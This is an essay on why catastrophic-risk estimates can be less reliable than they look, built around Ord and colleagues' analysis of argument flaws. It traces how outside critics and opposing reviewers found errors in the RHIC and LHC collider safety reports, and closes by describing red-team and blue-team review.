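# How Catastrophic-Risk Claims Are Tested by Opposing Teams, Independent Re-derivation and Outside Criticism

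## Why a risk estimate can be less reliable than it looks

A catastrophic-risk claim is a statement about whether a very large disaster is likely enough to matter. Most such claims come from safety reviews, which assess whether an activity is safe enough to go ahead and usually end in a report. Physicists have reviewed particle colliders, engineers have reviewed nuclear reactors, and AI companies now publish risk reports on their own models. The conclusion is often a very small probability of disaster, or a flat statement that there is no danger.

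With ordinary hazards, experience corrects a bad estimate. An insurer who misjudges how often houses burn down learns of it from the claims. Nobody can check the estimated chance of a worldwide disaster against repeated disasters, and a clean record is little help with an activity that nobody has tried before. If a model also predicts smaller and more common accidents, its users can partly test it by comparing those predictions with what happened. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes a further obstacle, which is that a proper risk assessment of an experiment at the edge of knowledge may need facts that the experiment is meant to discover.

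So the reader of a safety review mostly has to rely on its argument, which may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out the implications in *Probing the Improbable*. All three were then at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied large-scale risks.

### The missing half of the sum

Suppose that a group of experts examines some activity and puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this figure is conditional. It is the chance of catastrophe given that the experts' argument is sound. The experts cannot fully fold in the chance that their own argument is broken, because that would take a further argument about the first one, which might be broken too. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The experts supply P(X | A), the probability of X if A holds. Whoever has to decide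 needs P(X), and the rules of probability connect the two:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The experts' figure leaves out the second product. In the worked example, the argument looks very solid, so Ord and colleagues put the chance of a flaw at only one in a thousand. They also suppose that catastrophe is very unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and set that probability at one in a thousand too. The first product is then just under one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The total is a little over one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second product. If the experts instead conclude that catastrophe is impossible, P(X | A) is zero, but P(X) is still one in a million.

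Neither of the added numbers is a measurement, and P(X | not A) is much the less certain of the two. It is roughly what one would believe about the danger if the experts' argument turned out to be worthless. A slip in a proof of safety does not make the activity dangerous. Someone who would have put the disaster at one in a million without any review gets a total of about two in a billion from the same formula, which is hardly a correction, while someone who would have said one in ten gets one in ten thousand. The formula therefore yields no corrected risk until somebody defends a value for P(X | not A). Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values are probably out of reach, and hold only that crude ones are enough to change how one reads a very small risk estimate. Because P(X | not A) cannot exceed one, the term left out of the original estimate cannot exceed the chance of a flaw.

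The adjustment also matters only when the estimated risk is very small and the stakes are very high. An extra one in 100,000 barely changes a risk of 10%, making it 10.001%, but it doubles a risk of 0.001%. An additional one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths adds a thousand expected deaths, while the same addition to the chance of a house fire is too small to matter.

### Theory, model and calculation

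Risk analysts commonly separate uncertainty about the model from uncertainty about the numbers that go into it. Ord and colleagues find this too crude, since it leaves out plain mistakes in the working and failures of the background science. They divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For the chance that a particular asteroid hits the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model describes this asteroid, with its position, speed and mass, and embodies decisions such as whether to include the pull of the other planets. The calculations turn the model into a probability. A theory error, then, means that the background science is inadequate, a model error that someone has applied it wrongly to the case, and a calculation error that the sums are wrong. The test is adequacy and not truth: Newtonian mechanics is good enough for many purposes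 and useless for the orbits of electrons. With T, M and C for adequate theory, adequate model and correct calculations, the argument is sound with probability

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

on the assumption that the arithmetic is as likely to go wrong in a good model as in a bad one.

A risk estimate can be wrong because of a calculation error. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because control software from the contractor, Lockheed Martin, used Imperial units where NASA's software expected metric ones. Other errors go unnoticed for years. A search routine in the standard libraries of the programming language Java was nine years old when someone found a bug in it that shows up only with very large lists. Similar bugs could affect disaster calculations, which also use unusual inputs.

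The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 is the standard example of a model error. The designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers understood the relevant physics, but their model of the explosion neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and irradiated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one fisherman. The error occurred even though the designers were capable physicists, worked in a hard science and knew the stakes were high.

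Ord and colleagues' example of a theory error is the Victorian physicist Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old; the modern figure is about 4.5 billion. They blame his ignorance of radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) shows that this common explanation is mistaken and that the error was in Kelvin's model. He treated the Earth as a rigid, uniform body that had started hot and was losing heat by conduction. As such a body ages, its cooled outer skin thickens and the temperature rises less steeply with depth, so measuring that rise gives an age. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry showed that if heat moves more freely in the deep interior, for instance by convection, the rise near the surface stays steep for far longer, and the same measurements fit an age of two or three billion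 years. Including radioactive heat would hardly have changed Kelvin's result, because in 100 million years conduction can draw heat from only the outermost 100 kilometres.

Kelvin did make a theory error about the Sun. He calculated that it could have shone at its present rate for no more than 100 million years, because nobody yet knew of nuclear fusion and gravity was the only plausible source of its energy. He then had two estimates that agreed with each other and came from different evidence, but were both wrong.

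### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues based the one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw on retractions, the formal withdrawal of published papers. In MEDLINE, a large biomedical database, the raw rate was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model they cite estimated that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The raw rate has risen since. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* counts 14,717 retractions among 24.5 million papers from 1999 to 2022 in the related database PubMed, or 6 in 10,000. In *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found that the rate across all fields had doubled about every 5.6 years, and that journals had retracted 0.12% of the papers published in 2021, or 1.2 in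 1,000, which is within the model's range.

The retraction rate is a poor measure of honest error, though. Ord and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that 62% of retractions were due to unintentional mistakes. Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012), in *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications*, examined all 2,047 biomedical and life-science articles that PubMed listed as retracted in May 2012, using misconduct investigations and news reports as well as the journals' notices. They attributed 21.3% to error and 67.4% to misconduct. If a similar share holds today, the rate of retraction for error is nearer 1 in 4,000 than 1 in 1,000. But a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws must be higher than this, by an unknown factor. None of these figures is specific to safety reviews, which may get more scrutiny than the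 average paper or may have fewer people able to scrutinise them.

Ord and colleagues estimated how often calculations go wrong by looking at drug errors in hospitals, where staff have every reason to calculate correctly. Studies of drug charts found errors in 1.2% to 31% of administrations, with a median of about 5%, and 15 to 40% of those errors concerned the dose. That makes a dose error in about 1 to 2% of administrations. People who estimate risks are probably better at arithmetic than busy health workers and have more time to correct themselves, but their error rate is perhaps not many orders of magnitude lower, so Ord and colleagues guess that there is one mistake per thousand simple calculations. If that is near the truth, a chain of a hundred such calculations has almost a 10% chance of containing at least one uncaught mistake.

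Errors also seem to be common in published statistics, though most would not invalidate a paper. Ord and colleagues cite a 2004 study by García-Berthou and Alcaraz, which found that about 11% of statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* covers a far larger sample of 16,695 articles. In 49.6% of them, at least one p-value, the usual measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, did not match the statistics printed with it. In 12.9%, at least one mismatch changed whether the result counted as significant.

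The 2004 study itself contained an error. Jeng (2006), in *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests*, showed that its analysis of the last digits of published numbers used a test under conditions in which the test isn't valid. The 11% figure came from a separate analysis. Phillips, MacLehose and Kaufman (2008), in *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, collected more data and found that the digits were unevenly distributed after all, though probably for reasons other than miscalculation. They add that the original reviewers had missed the faulty test, and that they themselves had missed a further problem, which another statistician pointed out.

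Ord and colleagues allowed that the hard sciences may be less prone to error than applied ones. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, gives reason to doubt that this helps much. He compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each with a stated margin of error. If the errors had followed a bell curve with those margins, two measurements of the same quantity would have differed by more than five standard uncertainties about 6 times in ten million. They did so 2.4% of the time in particle physics, 2.0% in medicine and 12% in comparisons between laboratories. Although these are errors in measurements, they also bear on arguments about safety, because an author who gets a tiny probability from the far end of a bell curve may be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

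### Expectation bias

Expectation bias, the tendency to reach the answer one wants or expects instead of the correct one, pushes errors in one direction, which makes them more harmful than errors that fall evenly on both sides. Ord and colleagues expect it to affect both advocates of an activity, who hope to find it safe, and protesters, who hope to find it dangerous. Johnson adds that for leading-edge experiments, the people competent to judge the risk are often those running the experiment, or their friends.

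Jeng, the physicist who caught the faulty digit test, also collected cases from his own field in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*. In one, Nichols and Hull, the first to measure the pressure of light, reported agreement with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Later physicists rechecked the data and found a wrong physical constant, base-ten logarithms where natural ones belonged, and several muddled units. With the mistakes corrected, the agreement was only to within 10%. Jeng thinks Nichols and Hull had no reason to look further because the result pleased them, and that they would have looked harder if the same mistakes had pushed the answer the other way. This can happen without any dishonesty, because people stop checking sooner when they like the result.

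In another case, a change of procedure removed the bias. William Fairbank's group, looking for free quarks, measured electric charges on small metal spheres and got values close to minus one third, zero and plus one third of the electron's charge, as the quark theory required. Critics suspected the long calculations that turned the raw data into results. The group then added an unknown random number to the data and removed it only after finishing all the calculations. The charges came out at 0.189 and 0.253, which fitted no major theory.

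### Objections to the formula

If an argument may be wrong, the risk could be lower than the experts think as well as higher. Ord and colleagues accept this in general but deny it for very small estimates. The formula raises the experts' figure whenever P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is wrong, is larger than P(X | A), the probability if it is right. When P(X | A) is one in a billion, practically any defensible value of P(X | not A) is larger. By the same reasoning, if someone argues that a catastrophe is almost certain, the chance of a flaw in the argument lowers the probability.

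A harder objection is that the argument would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. The reply is that where no plausible mechanism leads from the pencil to the disaster, *not* dropping it is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two expected losses cancel. Johnson responds to a version of this objection from defenders of CERN's collider, who often said that quantum mechanics gives a tiny probability to anything, including a pen falling through a table or the machine producing dragons. He calls this a straw man, because the critics had named a particular mechanism and were not relying on quantum uncertainty in general.

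This works better for pencils than for cases where a mechanism is imaginable but has little support. *Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)*, which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, connects the problem with "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a return so vast that even a minute chance of his honesty seems to justify handing it over. Its answer is that one has to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the concern. That seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves open who counts as an expert. Ord and colleagues give no threshold for a plausible mechanism, and the formula cannot supply one.

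They also apply the argument to themselves. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. The estimate in the example then becomes 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million. Even a reader who thinks they are very probably wrong therefore gets an estimate about a hundred times higher than the experts' figure. The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on the one-in-a-million result, which depends on a rough guess about P(X | not A).

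### What a second argument adds, and three ways to look for errors

Some chance of a flaw always remains, but Ord and colleagues say that a second, independent argument can shrink it. If two arguments for safety each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With P(X | not A) still at one in a thousand, the missing term drops from one in a million to one in a billion, and the total is about two in a billion. That total is a little too low, because the failure of two separate arguments for safety would itself be a reason to raise P(X | not A).

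This result depends on the two arguments being unrelated. A shared error is a mistake two groups both make because they have a source, assumption or habit in common. If both arguments rest on one assumption that has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being false, they fail together at least that often, and the total cannot fall below about one in ten million, however good the rest is. Knowing the expected answer can cause similar errors. Jeng recounts that the American physicist Samuel Barnett measured a magnetic property of the electron, whose true value is about 2, and got 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing that Einstein and de Haas had found about 1, he repeated his experiments and reported between 1.1 and 1.4.

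Ord and colleagues think that replication and opposing teams could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. They give no measurements to support this, and the methods differ in which errors they can catch.

Finding calculation errors requires other people to check the derivation or re-derive the result independently. Checkers go through the original derivation step by step, looking for mistakes. In an independent re-derivation, a second group starts from the original question and does not use the first group's model or calculations. Because the second group has to build its own model, it may also expose a bad modelling choice, which checking the arithmetic alone would not. Neither method helps much if both groups rely on the same inadequate theory.

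One way to counter expectation bias is to involve people who have a motive to find the opposite answer. Ord and colleagues recommend a scheme proposed by the physicist Francesco Calogero, in which a blue team assesses the risk as objectively as it can while a red team tries, with sound arguments, to show that the danger is real. The red team's members are devil's advocates, who argue against a view whatever they themselves believe. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents really do disagree, and they jointly design the study, or list the evidence, that would settle their dispute. Both methods are meant to catch model errors that favour the hoped-for answer and dangers that nobody on the first team cared to pursue.

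However, a red team from the same field as the blue team has read the same textbooks, so it may miss errors in the theory and assumptions so familiar that insiders no longer notice them. Outside criticism is meant to catch these. It comes from people nobody commissioned to do the review, whether experts in other fields or members of the public. Perry's challenge to Kelvin in *Nature* was an example, questioning Kelvin's assumptions rather than his mathematics. According to *American Scientist*, Kelvin and nearly everyone else missed the point.

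## How errors in the collider safety reports were found

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at higher energies than any earlier machine had given to heavy nuclei. A magazine article about it in March drew many worried letters, according to Scientific American's *The Safety of Strangelets*. The magazine's July issue printed one from Walter Wagner, later a campaigner against the collider, who asked whether the collisions could create small black holes that would consume the planet. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. But he raised another possibility, a hypothetical particle called a strangelet, and compared it to ice-9, a science-fiction substance that freezes an ocean on contact. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) points out that the strangelet scare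 thus seems to have begun with Wilczek's attempt to calm fears about black holes.

That month Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the disaster scenarios. Their report and a parallel one from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, drew published criticism, and the Brookhaven panel revised its report in public. Most of the errors can therefore be traced to the people who found them.

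### Strangelets and the Moon

Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks. No two quarks of the same kind can occupy the same state, so when many are packed together, some must occupy high-energy states. If some of them turned into strange quarks, a heavier third kind, they could occupy lower-energy states. In 1984 Edward Witten suggested that this might reduce the total energy by more than the strange quarks' extra mass would add. Matter containing all three kinds, small lumps of which are called strangelets, would then be more stable than ordinary nuclei.

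A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei and sit harmlessly in the surrounding material like an unusual atom, but a negatively charged one would attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until it was negative again, and then attract another. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, estimated that this runaway process could leave a ball with the mass of the Earth and a radius of about 100 metres.

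*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by the Brookhaven panel of Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, set out four conditions for a strangelet disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small strangelets would have to last long enough to do harm, their stable form would have to be negatively charged, and collisions between heavy nuclei would have to be able to make them. The panel thought each of these unlikely.

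The panel also offered an argument that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei, have been striking the Moon for about five billion years. The Moon has no atmosphere, and its surface is rich in iron. The panel estimated that some 10²⁸ energetic collisions between iron nuclei have occurred there, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions planned for RHIC's ten-year life. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would have turned into strange matter long ago.

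The first version of the report, dated 28 September 1999, ended with the claim that cosmic-ray collisions gave "ample reassurance". Marburger used the same reasoning in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999), telling the public that collisions of comparable energy had occurred naturally for billions of years. The laboratory issued the statement on 6 October, two days after celebrating the collider's commissioning.

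### The rival calculation at CERN

Dar and colleagues at CERN made their own calculation and found a weakness in the lunar argument. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, the products move at close to the speed of light. A strangelet would be about as fragile as a nucleus, so it would almost certainly break up before it came to rest. At RHIC, however, two beams of equal energy meet head-on, and a strangelet from the middle of the collision could be nearly at rest. Below about a tenth of the speed of light, it would have a fair chance of surviving. If strangelets form only in the middle of collisions, none would survive on the Moon, and the Moon's existence is no evidence about RHIC's safety. This was a model error in Ord and colleagues' sense, because the physics was sound but the Moon might be the wrong stand-in for the collider.

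Dar and colleagues did not expect strangelets to behave like this, because in theory they are more likely to form among the fast fragments of the nuclei. But they wanted a limit that would hold in the worst case, so they considered the head-on collisions that occasionally happen between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the interstellar gas until a forming star swept them up, and would then destroy the star in something like a supernova.

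Dar and colleagues estimated that if each RHIC collision has a probability p of making a slow strangelet, a star like the Sun would have swept up an average of 10¹⁶ × p strangelets. In a galaxy of 25 billion stars that has existed for 10 billion years, strangelets would destroy about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars a year. Typical galaxies have fewer than five supernovae per thousand years, and Dar and colleagues judged that 50% more would have conflicted with what astronomers know about supernovae, so p is below 10⁻¹⁹. At 20 billion collisions a year, the chance of disaster at RHIC is then below 2 in a billion per year, or 2 in 100 million over ten years, a limit they called "fool-proof".

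Dar and colleagues were less satisfied with the result for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was then building and which would also collide heavy nuclei. Nature produces far fewer head-on collisions at the LHC's higher energy, and the safety margin shrinks by a factor of about 53,000. The same arithmetic then limits the risk to only about one in 10,000 per year. They advised improving this limit or relying more on the theory of nuclear collisions.

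Jaffe and colleagues had seen the CERN paper in manuscript, and the first version of their own paper already conceded that the lunar limit fails in the worst case. They relied on the supernova limit for that case. They also recalculated the rate of head-on collisions in space, got the same number, and argued that the CERN group had been too cautious. But both groups had wrongly assumed that a strangelet in space would last the millions of years it takes for a star to form. Because the recalculation followed the CERN group's model, it confirmed the arithmetic but did not expose this error.

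### Objections from outside the panels

Wagner and Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, found the error from outside the panels. Both wrote to the Brookhaven panel about strangelets that decay. A strangelet that lasted one second would have time to stop in the material around RHIC and begin absorbing nuclei, but the same strangelet in space would decay harmlessly long before it reached a star. The supernova limit therefore does not apply to strangelets of this kind.

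In their May 2000 revision, Jaffe and colleagues thanked both men and accepted the point. They still considered the scenario highly contrived, because they estimated that even a lifetime of a ten-millionth of a second was close to the maximum. They also noted that a short lifetime does not affect the lunar argument, since a slow strangelet on the Moon would have as long to react as one at RHIC. Given the objections they accepted, both limits fail only if strangelets emerge nearly at rest and are also short-lived. But the panel conceded that no wholly satisfactory limit based on observation alone remained.

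At least one of Wagner's objections was wrong. He had suggested that a positively charged strangelet would fuse with light elements and grow without limit. The panel calculated the rate of fusion with hydrogen at room temperature and got about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ per second, which is far too low for such growth.

Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, looked for more gaps, deliberately playing devil's advocate. He showed that even if strangelets are not made at rest, the lunar limit can fail if collisions between gold nuclei make strangelets and collisions involving iron do not. The panel had calculated limits for iron hitting iron and for gold hitting iron, but the Moon provides too few collisions of gold with gold, the case most like RHIC, to give any limit. Calogero (2001), in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, gave a reason the difference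 might matter. Strangelets might be stable only above a mass of about 300 protons or neutrons, and two gold nuclei together contain nearly 400, while two iron nuclei contain only 112.

Kent also found that the supernova limit depended heavily on a guess. Dar and colleagues had assumed, by analogy with nuclei, that strangelets survive collisions below a tenth of the speed of light. The limit varies with the cube of this speed, so if the true value is a hundredth of the speed of light, the limit is a thousand times weaker. Kent also raised more exotic possibilities, such as that strangelets might become harmless after absorbing hydrogen, the main element in space, but not after absorbing heavier nuclei. He said that none of this affected the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets.

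Calogero compared the two versions of the Brookhaven report and noticed that the panel had removed the closing sentence about "ample reassurance" from the revision. The panel instead wrote that the limits from cosmic rays were not central to the case for safety, which rested on basic physics.

### Misread probabilities

Other mistakes concerned what the limits meant, and finding them took only careful checking. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2000) examined the CERN group's statement that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. A limit of 2 in a billion per year allows for one expected catastrophe over that time, so it showed only that RHIC was unlikely to destroy the Earth very early in such a run. The Brookhaven panel had made a similar mistake when it described the CERN result as 100 million times below the value required for safety, because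 at that "required" value RHIC would be expected to make one dangerous strangelet in its lifetime.

The panel's comments on the Moon had the same fault. For iron hitting iron at RHIC's energy, the panel estimated that if collisions were just dangerous enough for RHIC to make one dangerous strangelet, about 10,000 would have survived on the Moon. It called this "a comfortable margin of error". But if the Moon gets 10,000 strangelets for every one at RHIC, its survival shows only that the risk at RHIC is at most about one in 10,000.

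In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at how the confusion arose. If RHIC were expected to make one strangelet, the expected number on the Moon would have been 10,000, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. This calculation rules out only a near-certain disaster at RHIC. If the risk at RHIC were one in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would have been one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been e⁻¹, or about 37%, so its survival is hardly evidence against a risk of that size.

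The revision made each limit ten times stronger because the panel now allowed for strangelets that would break up at RHIC as well as on the Moon. The table gives the limits for ten years of running and the expected deaths, assuming a risk equal to the revised limit and a world population of six billion.

| Lunar collisions treated as equivalent to RHIC's | Limit implied in 1999 | Limit in 2000 | Expected deaths at the 2000 limit |
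| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iron on iron, energy of an older accelerator | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Gold on iron, energy of an older accelerator | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | none | none | no limit |

Kent applied the same multiplication to the CERN group's main limit. Two in 100 million times six billion people is 120 expected deaths. This is an upper limit for RHIC, not an estimate, and Kent stressed that the true risk could well be zero. To judge whether the limit alone was reassuring enough, he asked whether anyone would go ahead if the risk were known to equal it. An experiment certain to kill 120 bystanders would not get permission. People normally treat a small chance of a great loss as at least as bad as losing the average amount for certain, which is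 why they buy insurance. A risk at the limit should therefore not get permission either.

De Rújula, who led the CERN panel, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent had the stronger argument, since expected loss is a standard measure of risk. There is more room for dispute about how small the risk must be. British rules for radioactive waste aim to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Kent argued that scaling this limit to the whole population gives one well below 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and that counting future generations could lower it to 10⁻²². Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred to compare the risk from colliders with the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, perhaps 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per year. Kent replied that people are not normally entitled to impose a new risk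 on others without their agreement just because another risk already exists.

Kent's 2004 paper in *Risk Analysis*, which was about other people's careless use of numbers, had errors too. In 2015 the legal scholar Eric Johnson queried some of its figures, and Kent found that he had doubled the probability in the weakest lunar limit. He had also listed the limits in a different order from the panel's. Neither mistake affected his argument. The first Brookhaven version contained a similar error. It gave the rate of iron collisions on the Moon as 2 × 10¹³ per second, some 300 times too high for the total printed beside it. The revision gives 6 × 10¹⁰ per second and the same total.

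The corrections had little effect outside the scientific literature. Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original report, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek reauthorisation or publicise the changes. The collider began its experiments in the summer of 2000. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version.

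### The physicists' reply

None of this weakened the theoretical case for safety. Jaffe and colleagues had said from the start that theory alone excluded a disaster, and they added in the revision that a dangerous strangelet is no more likely if the cosmic-ray limits fail.

Strangelets are cold and dense, while the debris of a collision is extremely hot, so a collision is unlikely to produce one. The first Brookhaven version cites a model, fitted to data from an older Brookhaven accelerator, which predicts one strangelet of 20 mass units in about 2 × 10²⁷ collisions. Another model predicts one in 10⁴³. RHIC was to produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, so even the higher estimate implies an expected number of about 10⁻¹⁶ strangelets in ten years, which would satisfy Kent's threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ per year. These figures are for positively charged strangelets. Negatively charged ones need more strange quarks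 and should be rarer still. Both models also predict fewer strangelets at higher energies. A third mechanism might have made strangelets more likely at RHIC, but the panel thought the available data counted against it. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) reports that Jack Sandweiss, a member of the panel, later led a search that found no strangelet candidate.

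The Brookhaven panel and the CERN group disagreed mainly about how far to trust such models. The panel held that theory is reliable when it gives a safety margin of many orders of magnitude, and that a disaster would require several independent arguments to fail at once. The CERN group thought physicists understood the forces between quarks too poorly to say whether strangelets are stable, so it wanted a limit based on observation.

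Calogero doubted that the arguments were independent. A strangelet of the relevant size would contain around a thousand quarks, and unexpected collective behavior among so many quarks could undermine several of the panel's conditions at once. He also objected to a colleague who wanted to multiply the probability from theory by the limit from cosmic rays. If a box is known to hold one black and one white ball, and half of past draws have been black, the chance of drawing black is still a half, not a quarter.

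The physicists could fairly say that their main argument had not depended on the limits that failed. But the first version had presented those limits as sufficient by themselves, and Marburger passed that part on to the public.

### The bias of having survived

Both versions of the Brookhaven report also discussed vacuum decay, the possibility that empty space is not in its most stable state and that a violent enough collision could trigger a change to a more stable one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The panel argued that about 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions had already taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected us. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by this number gives a risk of at most 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

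Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a flaw in this reasoning. Nobody would survive vacuum decay reaching the Earth, so observers always find that their own planet has survived, even if such disasters have destroyed most planets. Survival alone therefore cannot show that these disasters are rare. Tegmark was a cosmologist, and Bostrom was a philosopher who had written a book on this kind of bias. The error they found was one of inference, so more work on particle collisions would not have exposed it.

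For strangelets and black holes, Tegmark and Bostrom suggested looking at objects whose destruction we would have survived, such as the other planets. That method fails for vacuum decay, which would destroy any observers before they could detect it, so they used the date of the Earth's formation instead, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would have lasted that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. From estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters happen less than about once in a billion years at any given place.

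Kent found a mistake in the first version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, which applied this argument more widely. He pointed out in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that most disasters can destroy a planet only once it exists. Suppose that one planet formed three billion years after the Big Bang and another after nine billion, and that observers take 4.5 billion years to evolve on each. Both planets have to survive for the same 4.5 billion years, so finding oneself on the later planet is no evidence of how common disasters are. The argument works only for disasters, such as vacuum decay, that could also have ruined the region before the planet formed. In the extended version of December 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom use the Earth's formation date for vacuum decay and thank Kent and two others for spotting loopholes.

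The extended version still had a second problem. To derive a limit on collider risk from the rate of natural disasters, Tegmark and Bostrom used the Brookhaven report's statement that nature would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times more often than accelerators. This gave a risk below 10⁻¹² per year. Kent, crediting the point to the physicist Rainer Plaga, objected that the factor was only about ten on the panel's own most cautious assumptions. The new limit therefore still depended on how closely natural collisions resemble those in a collider, which was uncertain.

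### Black holes at the LHC

By 2008 the LHC was nearly ready, and attention had returned to black holes. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity is strong enough at very short distances for the collider to create microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate almost at once, by a process Stephen Hawking predicted. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, asked what would happen if they did not.

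The CERN group's 1999 objection also applies here. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it could pass through the Earth, while a slow one made by the collider might stay inside and grow. Giddings and Mangano therefore divided the theories by how fast a trapped black hole would consume the Earth. In some theories, this would take longer than the remaining life of the Sun, so there is no practical danger. For the rest, they used evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop fast black holes. Under these theories, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed such stars, but astronomers observe stars of both kinds that are far older than this would allow.

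An error about evaporation would not by itself overturn the conclusion, because the second part of the argument assumes that evaporation does not happen. Ord and colleagues recommend building arguments this way. A shared error is still possible, because the growth rates and the fate of the stars depend on the same theories of gravity.

Each part can also contain errors. Suppose that a derivation has 30 steps and that each has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an uncaught mistake, a tenth of the rate Ord and colleagues guessed for simple calculations. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%. Suppose also that the case for the LHC's safety rested on that derivation alone. With a population of six billion, keeping the expected number of deaths below one would then require, by their formula, that the chance of catastrophe given a flawed derivation be below about one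 in 20 million. To meet Kent's threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ per year, the yearly chance would have to be below about 3 in 10 trillion. A physicist may well believe that it is, since the black holes would first have to exist and then fail to evaporate, but that belief would need grounds other than the derivation.

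## How a red team and a blue team examine a risk

Neither Brookhaven nor CERN had commissioned anyone to attack the case for collider safety, so volunteers such as Kent and Wagner did most of that work. Calogero thought the official reviews had all been blue-team work, done in good faith by competent people who were sometimes too conscious of public relations. His proposal, first published in 2000, was to commission the attack along with the review.

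The terms come from US military exercises in which, according to the EA Forum's entry on red teams, a red team played the enemy and attacked while a blue team defended, so that planners could find weak points. The use of red dates from the Cold War, when it stood for the Soviet side, according to *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate"), an article in an Israeli army journal. The term "devil's advocate" is much older. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*, traces it to Pope Sixtus V, who in the late sixteenth century created an official post to document every possible argument against a candidate for sainthood.

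### The procedure

After the blue team has made its objective assessment and the red team has made its case for danger, the blue team can reply that the red team's case needs too many far-fetched worst-case assumptions or stretches the meaning of "dangerous" too far. The teams then compare their results, and especially the analyses behind them, and their debate informs the people who have to decide. In Ord and colleagues' version, the teams criticise each other several times and update their models and estimates as they go.

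Calogero wanted a second team for two reasons. A risk assessment involves many choices between the most plausible assumption and the worst case, so competent groups can reach different figures, and comparing their work shows where they chose differently. A second team also makes it less likely that everyone will overlook a scenario.

The blue team is supposed to give its best estimate, while the red team gives the most alarming one it can honestly defend. The average of the two is therefore a number that neither team believes. Knowing which steps the teams disagree on, and by how much, is more useful.

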